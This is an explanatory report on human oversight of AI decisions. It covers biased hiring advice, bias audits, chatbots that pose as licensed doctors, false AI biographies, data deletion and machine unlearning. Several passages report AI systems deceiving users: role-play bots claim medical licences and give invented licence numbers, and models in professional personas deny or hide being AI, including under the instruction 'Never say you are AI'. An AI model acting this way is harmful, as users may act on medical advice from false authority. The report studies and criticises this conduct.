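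Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, ran the first for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Some professionals had no AI, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

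The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men with the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

However, the overseers often rejected the AI's advice. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, according to the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Overseers can therefore reject a biased system's advice often and still produce biased results. This happened partly because they overrode advice to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's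 interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, found a stronger effect. Its 528 US participants, recruited online, made 1,526 usable decisions. For each one, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's advice so they could control how biased it was. The table shows their estimates of how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates.

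| AI advice | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Favoured neither group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Some participants followed the advice even though they thought it was poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13% away from stereotypes, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

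The effect may be smaller in real hiring. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, and most participants had little or no hiring experience. Neither experiment involved complaints, and a reviewer who knows about an allegation may look harder for bias. But the professionals in the European study had also been warned, and the generic model still changed whom they chose.

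These results support a different kind of review for bias complaints. The investigator could mix the nurse's corrected CV with nine others from similar applicants, remove names and other clues to sex, and ask a recruiter who hasn't seen the AI's scores to rate all ten. Hiding only the scores would not be enough, because the European professionals had their own preferences. If the recruiter rates her well above applicants whom the system scored in the 60s, her score of 41 needs an explanation.

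### Setting tests and suspending the system

Organisations can do much of the group inquiry before anyone complains. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK regulator, recommends a written plan for testing a system's accuracy and bias. The plan should state the criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error. Senior managers should receive the results.

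The ICO gives no figures for sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 30% and 40%, an analyst needs about 350 women and 350 men. With 200 women and 250 men, the chance is only about 60%, so finding no gap in a small sample is weak evidence that a system is fair.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An organisation that compares 20 groups each month at a 5% significance level should expect about one significant gap a month even if its system is fair. It should check each gap on fresh data before drawing a conclusion.

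The toolkit also recommends logging every time a reviewer overrides the AI and why. The European experiment suggests recording which group gained from the override as well, because it is hard to tell from the number of overrides whether they made the results fairer. The ICO also suggests occasionally giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

One complaint rarely justifies suspending a whole system. Stronger reasons would be a setting that directly penalises a protected characteristic, repeated tests in which changing only that characteristic changes the score, or a large gap between groups of applicants for the same job that chance is unlikely to explain. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the problem.

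A rough calculation can help in doubtful cases. Suppose the hiring platform screens 200 women and 250 men a week, with the pass rates from the first example, and its inquiry will take four weeks. If bias causes the whole gap, the software will wrongly fail about 80 women in that time. Screening everyone by hand at $6 each would cost $10,800, or $135 for each of those women, assuming the human screeners are fair. If there is only an even chance that bias causes the gap, the cost rises to $270 for each woman expected to be wrongly failed, which is still probably less than a nurse would lose in missed shifts. The platform may also be able to switch off one feature, or stop automatic rejections, and keep the rest running.

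### When there is no demographic data

Many organisations don't know their applicants' ethnicity, disability or age, and Mobley's case shows how this can delay a group inquiry. The missing facts may be available indirectly. Lin's 2025 order cites an earlier case against Google in which the court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates as a proxy for age.

Such guesses tend to make real gaps look smaller. If an analyst guesses sex from first names and gets 10% of women and 10% of men wrong, the ratio in the first example rises from 0.75 to about 0.80, and z falls from 2.2 to about 1.8, so the gap is no longer significant at the usual cut-off.

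A voluntary survey is usually more accurate if enough people answer. The organisation should store the answers separately from applications, so that neither recruiters nor the scoring system can use them. In the nurse's case, the platform can begin without knowing anyone's sex, because the analyst can use CVs to check whether career breaks lower scores.

### Retaliation, confidentiality and unfounded allegations

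US and UK law protect people who allege discrimination in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. Software can put them at a disadvantage without anyone intending it, for example by ranking accounts with open disputes lower. The platform should therefore compare the nurse's invitations to work before and after her complaint, and keep checking for several months.

Hospitals don't need to know that she complained. The investigator needs her name, but the analyst can work with coded records, and the recruiter who rates the ten CVs shouldn't know which one led to the complaint. The platform shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court may order it to hand over the file. It should also avoid publishing results for very small groups. If only three men took career breaks, their average score could reveal a lot about each of them.

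Some allegations will be unfounded, but an organisation shouldn't demand proof before investigating, since it holds nearly all the evidence. It can start with quick checks, such as rerunning the CV and looking at the latest monthly figures. If neither shows a problem, the investigator can explain the result to the complainant and close the case, reopening it if new evidence appears. The organisation should still count the complaint, because several similar ones may indicate a problem its tests don't cover.

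### US policy on disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination laws, to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance on AI in hiring that it later deleted.

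However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal employment discrimination law in 1991, so workers and applicants can still bring disparate impact claims over race or sex. Whether an applicant can bring one over age may depend on which appeals court covers the area.

State laws differ. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally. Under a Texas law that took effect the same month, disparate impact alone does not prove an intent to discriminate. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026. Colorado's new law will add a right to human review of some decisions from January 2027.

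New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit, with fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. So an employer could pass the audit with a tool that disadvantages older applicants.

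## What should happen when professional credentials are misrepresented?

Public registers list who holds a licence in medicine, nursing and many other professions, so a reviewer can settle a dispute over a licence more easily than an allegation of bias. But the reviewer has to know whose credentials are in question. A chatbot may claim to hold a licence, a system may attribute the wrong licence to a real person, or automated screening may misjudge the credentials a person submits.

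| Error | Harm | Trigger | Reviewer | Authoritative record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system claims a licence or qualification | A user follows advice in the belief that a professional gave it | A claim to a title or licence number in the chat | Safety staff who can change or remove the bot, with a lawyer | The operator's record of what runs the bot; the register, for any number it gives |
| An AI system misstates a person's credentials | The person loses work or reputation, or a patient gets the wrong carer | A complaint, or a conflict with the register | Credentials staff who can correct the output | The licensing register, or the university for a degree |
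| A system accepts false credentials or rejects genuine ones | An unqualified person works, or a qualified one can't | A mismatch, a doubtful document or an appeal | Credentials staff who can question the applicant and the regulator | The register for the place where the person will work |

### Chatbots that claim a licence

Character.AI is a site where people talk to characters that other users created. One character, Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." In 2026 an investigator for the state of Pennsylvania told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the bot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit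 as a Doctor". It also claimed to be registered in the UK and licensed in Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid licence number.

By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. Pennsylvania sued the site's owner, Character Technologies, on 1 May, asking a state court to stop the unlawful practice of medicine. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed.

Other role-play sites have the same problem. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that bots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave journalists false Pennsylvania licence numbers, one of which was 12345. A Replika character said it couldn't give medical advice, but supplied a number after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim a licence in the same tests.

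Kindroid told White that its model invents a licence number just as it would a patient history, and cannot consult the medical board's register. This is probably accurate, but an invented number can still belong to a real clinician. If a state has issued 300,000 of a million possible numbers, a random one has a 30% chance of matching a clinician's. A reviewer should therefore look the number up, even though the bot's claim to hold the licence is certainly false.

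Escalation alone is too slow for these cases, because a user may act on the advice within minutes. The software should correct the claim in the same conversation and tell a user with real symptoms where to find care. A reviewer can then decide whether to rewrite the character or remove it.

### Where the state actions stand

In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over bots that posed as mental health professionals. Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes the state's allegations that some bots called themselves "psychologists," "therapists" and "doctors" and gave minors mental health advice. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. The court documents that Bot Mutiny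 reviewed for its December report include no ruling on the allegations.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case asking for protections in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They noted that the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, some with characters that present themselves as therapists. In the US, bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits but not government actions to enforce regulations, so Pennsylvania can probably still seek its order.

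The companies' main defence is that the characters are fiction and users have been warned. Character.AI labels its chats as fiction, and the other sites have similar disclaimers in their terms of service. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a doctor at Penn State, told White she wasn't convinced that users absorb these warnings. A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that if Pennsylvania wins, disclaimers may not protect a platform whose bots claim credentials or offer assessments.

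Companies may also argue that a bot's words are protected speech. Moen's (2026) *ai chatbot lawsuits* lists only one substantive ruling, from a case over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to hold that the bot's output was speech. The parties later settled, and the plaintiffs dropped the case in October 2026, so the question remains open.

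A bot can also cause harm without claiming a professional title. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. They argue that this was practising medicine without a licence. A trigger that searches only for words such as "doctor" would miss such a conversation, so an operator needs a separate trigger for advice on changing prescribed treatment.

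### California's AB 489 and similar laws

California already prohibited people from using certain titles, letters and phrases to falsely imply that they held a health care licence. AB 489 extends those rules to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers a system's advertising and its "functionality" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 489 (Bonta)*, 2025). A company can therefore break the law through what its chatbot writes, even if its advertisements are accurate. The law also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice when none is.

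According to the Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*, AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026. Each profession's licensing board enforces it, so a bot that poses as both a doctor and a psychologist could face action from two boards. AGORA's *California AB 489*, a summary in a database of AI laws, notes that boards can seek injunctions and that each improper use of a term is a separate violation. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists an enforcement code among the board's tasks for putting the law into practice.

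Counting each use separately makes a popular character a large legal risk. If a bot had 45,500 interactions in California and claimed a licence in 2% of them, that would be 910 violations. The reviewer should therefore search the character's other chats as well as the one in the complaint.

AB 489 covers only health care, so it does not apply to a bot that claims to be a lawyer or an accountant. It also regulates how a system presents itself, while some states restrict AI therapy itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In those states, removing the word "therapist" from a character's description may not be enough if the character still offers therapy.

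### Do models in a professional role admit to being AI?

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 open-weight models by giving them professional personas, such as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. Each conversation had four questions about the model's expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. Another model judged whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that an AI had written it.

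| Role | Admitted being AI, all four questions | Admitted being AI, first question |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 99.8% | 100% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% | 35.4% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% | 0.6% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% | 1.2% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% | 3.8% |

In one conversation, an AI claiming to be a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. It also acknowledged the limits of its knowledge, which could make the invented career more believable.

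Averaged over the four professional roles, DeepSeek-V3 disclosed most often, at 74.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B least often, at 2.8%. A model's size was a poor predictor of how often it disclosed. Reasoning at length before answering did not guarantee honesty either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B disclosed in 24.4% of answers, compared with 73.0% for the ordinary version.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon role, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6% when Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", although one model disclosed less often with this instruction. Telling the models to prioritise honesty in general raised disclosure only to 26.2%, and telling them that they were "roleplaying" as a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%.

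*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark by UK government researchers, asked models outright whether they were AI, which Diep's questions never did. It used questions written by real people and gave models roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, GPT-5.1 reached 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66% and GPT-4o reached 13%. Newer models are now available and may do better.

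But operators can easily undo good behaviour. When the researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the best performers, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. A company that buys a model with a good disclosure record therefore still has to test it with the company's own instructions. A person should approve any character described as having a licensed profession before the public can use it, since reading one prompt takes less time than reviewing thousands of chats.

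Waiting for users to ask whether they are talking to an AI is not a good safeguard either. Only 31% of the participants' attempts to find out were direct questions. Others asked about the speaker's life or suggested a video call. A user who asks a supposed psychiatrist where she trained may also be trying to find out whether she is an AI, so the software should treat that question as a trigger too.

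### False biographies of real people

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving an American gun rights group. According to the answer, Mark Walters, a radio host, was the group's treasurer and chief financial officer and was accused of embezzling its money. Walters had never held either job, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The court found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon established that the story was false. It also found that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or any recoverable damages. The case would be different if an employer read a false job history and rejected the applicant without explanation, but the applicant may never learn the reason.

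A person can also ask for a correction under data protection law, without having to prove lost income. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he used ChatGPT, it had produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children, mixed with correct details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

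The concern is reasonable, because a language model generates each answer from patterns learned in training, the wording of the question and any documents it has retrieved. It doesn't look up a stored biography that someone can edit. A web search may give it better evidence, but the error can return if a user switches the search off, rephrases the question or uses another version of the model.

Occasional errors are also hard to test for. Suppose a model gives a surgeon the wrong specialty in 5% of answers. A reviewer who asks the question 20 times after a repair has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no error even if the repair did nothing. The reviewer would need 59 correct answers in a row to reduce that chance below 5%, and should also vary the wording of the question.

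A company can stop a false story about a person by blocking their name, but this also stops accurate answers about that person and anyone who shares the name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when an answer contained certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as a convicted criminal. For questions about a licence, the company can do better by having the system take the answer from the register, or give no answer if it finds no entry.

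### Checking a licence against the register

The reviewer should start with the regulator's website or data service, because a certificate or screenshot can be forged or out of date. The reviewer searches by licence number, then compares the name, profession and status. Finding the person's name is not enough, because Pennsylvania's medical law, which the Department of State quotes in its complaint, requires a licence to be "valid, unexpired, unrevoked and unsuspended".

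The reviewer should also confirm that the applicant is the person on the register, for example by checking an identity document. Someone who uses a real nurse's name and licence number will pass a check that only confirms the licence exists. The reviewer should then record when they searched the register and set a date for the next search, since a regulator can suspend a licence the day after a successful check.

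Many mismatches have innocent explanations.

| Mismatch | Possible explanation | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The surname differs | The person married, divorced or changed their name | Match the number and date of birth, and ask for proof of the change |
| The licence has expired | A renewal is late, or the CV is old | Stop work that needs the licence and ask about the renewal |
| The register has no entry | A typing error, or a licence from another place | Ask for the number and search the right register |
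| The qualification is foreign | The person is licensed abroad but not yet locally | Check the home register and whether the local regulator has admitted them |
| The specialty differs | Software or the applicant confused experience with a licence | Compare the original CV with the register |

Automated checks often get foreign qualifications wrong because a degree and a licence are different things. A nurse from Manila may have a genuine degree and a current Philippine licence but still need to register with the UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) before working as a nurse in London. It would be wrong to call her credentials false or to list her as ready to work there. In the US, an agreement between many states lets nurses licensed in one member state work in the others, so a search of a single state's register can miss a valid right to practise.

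A credential mismatch is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 10,000 nurses apply to a platform and 20 of them use false credentials. The automated check flags 19 of those 20, but it also flags 3% of the honest applicants, about 299 people, because of changed names, typing errors and late updates. Only 19 of the 318 flagged applicants, or 6%, are dishonest, so a platform that rejected all 318 for fraud would be wrong about 299 of them.

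Such errors would also affect women and migrants more, since women change their surnames more often than men and migrants are more likely to have foreign qualifications. Automatic rejection could therefore create the kind of group difference that reviewers look for when investigating bias.

The platform can withhold shifts that require the disputed licence without accusing anyone. The reviewer should tell the applicant exactly what doesn't match and give them a chance to explain. Under UK law, falsely claiming to be a registered nurse is an offence only if the person intends to deceive, and a database search cannot establish intent. An altered certificate or a second false number would justify referring the case to a fraud investigator and, where patients may be at risk, to the regulator.

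### Correcting the nurse's profile

Once the hiring platform has saved a copy of the nurse's profile and hidden the false children's licence, a reviewer searches the NMC register with her number. The register lists adult and children's nursing as separate fields of practice, so the check takes a few minutes. The reviewer replaces the false line with the register's wording and marks the field so that the AI system cannot overwrite it, because the same mistake could return the next time she uploads a CV. Her score of 41 also needs recalculating.

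Next, the platform tells the hospitals that received the false information. Suppose 14 of them opened her profile and one has booked her for a children's ward on Friday. Someone should phone that hospital immediately, while the other 13 can get a message the same day. If she has already worked on a children's ward through the platform, that hospital needs to decide whether to check the care she gave. The notice should say that the platform's software made the mistake and that her CV was accurate, because a hospital that sees only a changed licence may suspect her of lying.

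The last task is to find similar errors. The platform should check the licences, because searching other CVs for "children's ward" would miss nurses who wrote "paediatric unit". If 1,800 profiles list a children's licence, a program can check all the licence numbers against the register and send the mismatches to a person. With 90 mismatches at ten minutes each, the review would take 15 hours.

The program should also look for profiles that omit a licence the nurse holds. Hospitals are unlikely to report these omissions because they never see the missing qualification.

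### Should platforms block every credential claim?

A platform that blocked every sentence in which a bot claims a professional title could prevent a case like Emilie's, but it would also block a hospital drama, a law student's practice cross-examination and a nurse's rehearsal of a difficult conversation with a consultant. These uses are valuable, and they deceive nobody who knows that the professional is imaginary.

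A user can move from fiction to a real question without saying so. Someone who has enjoyed a story about a psychiatrist for weeks may start describing their own depression to the same character. By then, a disclaimer they saw on the first day does little, but a reminder in the chat could still help.

Suppose a role-play site has 10,000 conversations a day in which a bot claims to be a doctor. In 9,700 the user is writing fiction, and in 300 the user wants real medical help. Blocking every claim would catch all 300 but interrupt 9,700 stories. A classifier that looks for real symptoms alongside the claim might catch 270 of the 300 and interrupt 485 stories. Compared with the classifier, blocking every claim would catch 30 more people who want real help but interrupt 9,215 more stories, or about 307 for each additional person.

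Whether that is worthwhile depends on the form the interruption takes. A short note outside the story, saying that the character is an AI and has no licence, is a small annoyance, so showing it 307 times to stop one person from changing their medicine on false authority seems worthwhile. Ending the conversation 307 times is harder to justify, especially if users then move to a site with no safeguards.

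A platform can therefore show the note whenever a bot claims a licensed profession, and stop the medical role-play when the user appears to need real help. The rule for licence numbers should be stricter. Very few stories need a realistic number, and writers can use an obvious placeholder instead, so the software can block all realistic ones with little effect on fiction. Teaching tools can have more freedom if a teacher supervises the exercise and the school has told students that the clinician is simulated.

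AB 489 has no explicit exception for fiction. A company could argue that a character in a story isn't offering care to anyone, but that argument weakens once the bot answers a question about the user's own symptoms. Human reviewers should therefore read a sample of the chats that the classifier treated as fiction, including long ones, where a shift from the story to the user's own health is easiest to miss.

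## Which data deletion requests need a human decision?

Software can safely complete a deletion request if the requester is logged in, the data concern nobody else and no one needs the data for another purpose. A human reviewer should decide the other cases, because an organisation can reverse a mistaken refusal in minutes but often can't recover deleted data.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, but only on one of six grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, lists them in its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

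- the organisation no longer needs the data for the original purpose
- the person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data
- the person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing
- the organisation used the data unlawfully
- EU or national law requires deletion
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent

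Even then, the organisation can refuse if it needs the data for one of five purposes: freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, and legal claims. Each exception covers only the data needed for that purpose, so a company that has to keep invoices for the tax authorities can't use that duty to justify keeping the customer's chats.

UK law has almost the same wording. California's right to delete, in the California Consumer Privacy Act, is easier to invoke but covers less.

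| | GDPR, Article 17 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Any personal data about the person | Data that the business collected from the person |
| Reason needed | One of the six grounds | None |
| Deadline | One month, or three for complex requests | 45 days, or 90 if the business gives notice |
| Grounds for refusal | The five exceptions | Completing a transaction, security, fixing faults, free speech, research, legal duties and claims, and some internal uses |
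| Who else must be told | Everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Suppliers that handle the data and companies that bought it, with a similar limit |

In California, the nurse could have her CV deleted but perhaps not her score of 41, because the hiring platform calculated the score itself.

### Which requests can software complete?

When a logged-in customer deletes one of their own chats, human review only adds delay and lets another person read the chat. A deletion request should go to a reviewer in five circumstances.

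A reviewer should handle deletion requests when the requester's identity is in doubt, such as when someone has lost access to the account or is writing for another person. A former partner who knows someone's password could also log in and delete years of messages. The GDPR allows an organisation with reasonable doubts about identity to ask for more information, but demanding a passport from every logged-in user would discourage valid requests. For these users, a confirmation message to the existing address is usually enough, especially if the service hides the data for 14 days before deleting it so that the real owner can object.

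Requests to delete **data about several people** need a human decision. The nurse's references describe her but also contain her former managers' names and opinions. In a shared chat, one person may want to delete what another wants to keep. A reviewer can often remove a name or a few messages and leave the rest.

Software can check each account against a list of records that the organisation must preserve under a legal hold, but a lawyer should decide how far the hold extends.

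A deletion request needs a human decision when the organisation claims an exception. The EDPB found that some organisations applied exceptions without considering the individual case. It recommends involving legal or compliance staff whenever an organisation refuses or postpones a request. Software can therefore grant routine requests but should not refuse any.

A deletion request needs a human decision when the data is relevant to an open dispute. To catch these requests, the deletion program has to search for unresolved complaints as well as formal legal holds. It will find the nurse's allegation only if someone has already recorded it.

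These checks need not create much work. If a service receives 2,000 requests a month and the checks flag 8% of them, reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each flagged request will need 40 hours a month. Reviewing every request at that pace would take 500 hours.

California's Delete Act has a useful rule for companies that trade in personal data. If they can't verify a deletion request, they must stop selling or sharing that person's data instead of deleting it. They can reverse that step later if the request turns out to be false.

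### Following a request through an AI service

An AI service may hold copies of the same sentence in several places, and deleting one copy often leaves the others.

| Where the data are | What deletion can achieve | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | Removes the name, contact details and settings | Payment records that tax law requires |
| Chat logs | Removes chats from live systems, often within 30 days | Backups, and chats under a legal hold |
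| Safety records | Removes them once the service no longer needs them | Flagged chats and risk scores |
| Saved memories | Removes the system's notes about the user | Old chats that could produce the same note again |
| Retrieval indexes | Removes a document and its index entries | Saved answers and copies in other indexes |
| Outputs about a named person | Removes a published profile or stored answer | Copies that users made, and the model's ability to write it again |
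| Training data | Keeps the data out of future models | Whatever existing models learned from them |

Closing an account may not erase the person's data. The EDPB found that some organisations let people delete a profile or an app but kept the account data in their internal systems. One organisation assumed that erasure requests did not cover personal data in emails.

Memories are easy to miss because a service may store them separately from chats. If a user mentions an illness and then deletes that chat, a note about the illness may remain and affect a later answer. The deletion screen should show related memories and offer to delete them along with the chat.

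A retrieval index is a searchable store that an AI system consults before it answers. It usually holds pieces of text and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. Deleting the text alone is not enough, because someone could reconstruct it from the embeddings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly.

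Deletion requests for safety records are harder to decide, because someone who used a chatbot to plan a fraud could ask for deletion to hide it. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep chats for up to two years if its systems had flagged them for breaking its rules, and to keep the safety scores for up to seven years. Fixed periods like these are reasonable for serious abuse. But automatic flags are sometimes wrong, so a user who disputes one should be able to have a person check it before the service uses it to refuse deletion.

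Restoring a backup can undo deletions. If a service restores Monday's backup on Friday, everything users deleted in between comes back. The EDPB accepts that editing backups is not always advisable, but it expects organisations to keep track of deletions and reapply them after a restoration.

### Can a trained model forget?

A trained model has no separate record for each person, so regulators disagree about whether the right to erasure applies to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, people can demand deletion of inputs and outputs but not changes to the model. That December, the EDPB instead said that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case. California has amended its privacy law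 to specify that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

A company can try to meet such a request in three ways.

**Output filtering** blocks certain answers after the model generates them. It is cheap and takes effect within minutes, so it suits urgent cases such as a false biography. But the information stays in the model, and the company has to keep the person's name, or a coded version of it, to know what to block.

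**Retraining** builds a new model without the person's data. It is the most reliable method, but no company can retrain a large model for every request. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version that requires less computation. They divided the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' answers. With 20 parts, deleting one person's data means retraining one model, which is about 5% of the work.

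The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 50 people whose data are spread at random ask for deletion, the expected number of models to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 18.5

so the company might as well retrain nearly everything. Most large language models are also single networks, which cannot be divided in this way after training. A realistic promise is to exclude the data from the next model and retire the old one by a stated date.

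**Machine unlearning** adjusts the existing model. A common method trains the model to do worse on the data it should forget while keeping its performance on everything else. Several experiments suggest that this often hides information without removing it.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned models before and after quantization, a routine step that rounds a model's internal numbers to make it cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before quantization and 83% after rounding to four bits. Unlearning had changed the numbers so little that many of them rounded to the same values as before. A company could therefore pass its own deletion test, then accidentally restore the information by compressing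 the model for public use.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried to recover facts that models had been trained to forget. They retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Keeping information out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents about biological threats, and the resulting models still resisted relearning the topic after 10,000 steps of further training on it.

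These experiments used models much smaller than today's best, and two of them concerned whole topics or sets of facts, which may behave differently from a few sentences about one person. Deeb and Roger's attack also works only if the attacker can retrain the model. Unlearning may therefore protect someone from ordinary users of a hosted chatbot, but it offers little protection once anyone can download the model. A reviewer should tell the requester which method the company used and should not say that the model has "deleted" the information.

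### A court order that overrode deletion

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The news publishers in the case also wanted to see how people used ChatGPT, and worried that deleted chats would contain a disproportionate share of the evidence.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Her order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025), covered even data that OpenAI would have deleted "at a user's request" or because privacy laws required it. Days later she refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris' summary, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The order applied to ordinary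 consumer accounts but not to OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu products.

OpenAI said in an October 2025 update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that its duty to keep new data indefinitely had ended on 26 September, after 136 days. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that on 9 October Wang signed the order releasing the company.

MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the agreement still required OpenAI to preserve data it already held from before 26 September, unless the data came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to preserve outputs from certain agreed accounts. So if an American user deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI still had to keep a copy in November, though it no longer had to for a British user who did the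 same. If the American deleted another chat in October, the normal deletion rules applied unless the account was on the agreed list.

Software can apply dates and countries like these, but only after a lawyer has turned the order into rules. The legal questions are difficult. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU or member state law, so it does not clearly cover an American court order, and a company may have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead. Someone also has to end the hold, or chats that users deleted years earlier could remain in a separate store long after the case is over.

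The company should also change what users see, because a button labeled as permanent deletion within 30 days is misleading during a legal hold. The company could use a short notice to tell users that the chat has disappeared from their account, but that a court requires the company to keep a copy that only the people handling the case can access.

### What happens when user chats are sold

The bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner in October 2026 shows that deletion rights can depend on who controls the data. The company offered its platform for sale along with the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale also included IP addresses, location-related metadata and risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged.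 Few users would think to ask the company to delete these scores.

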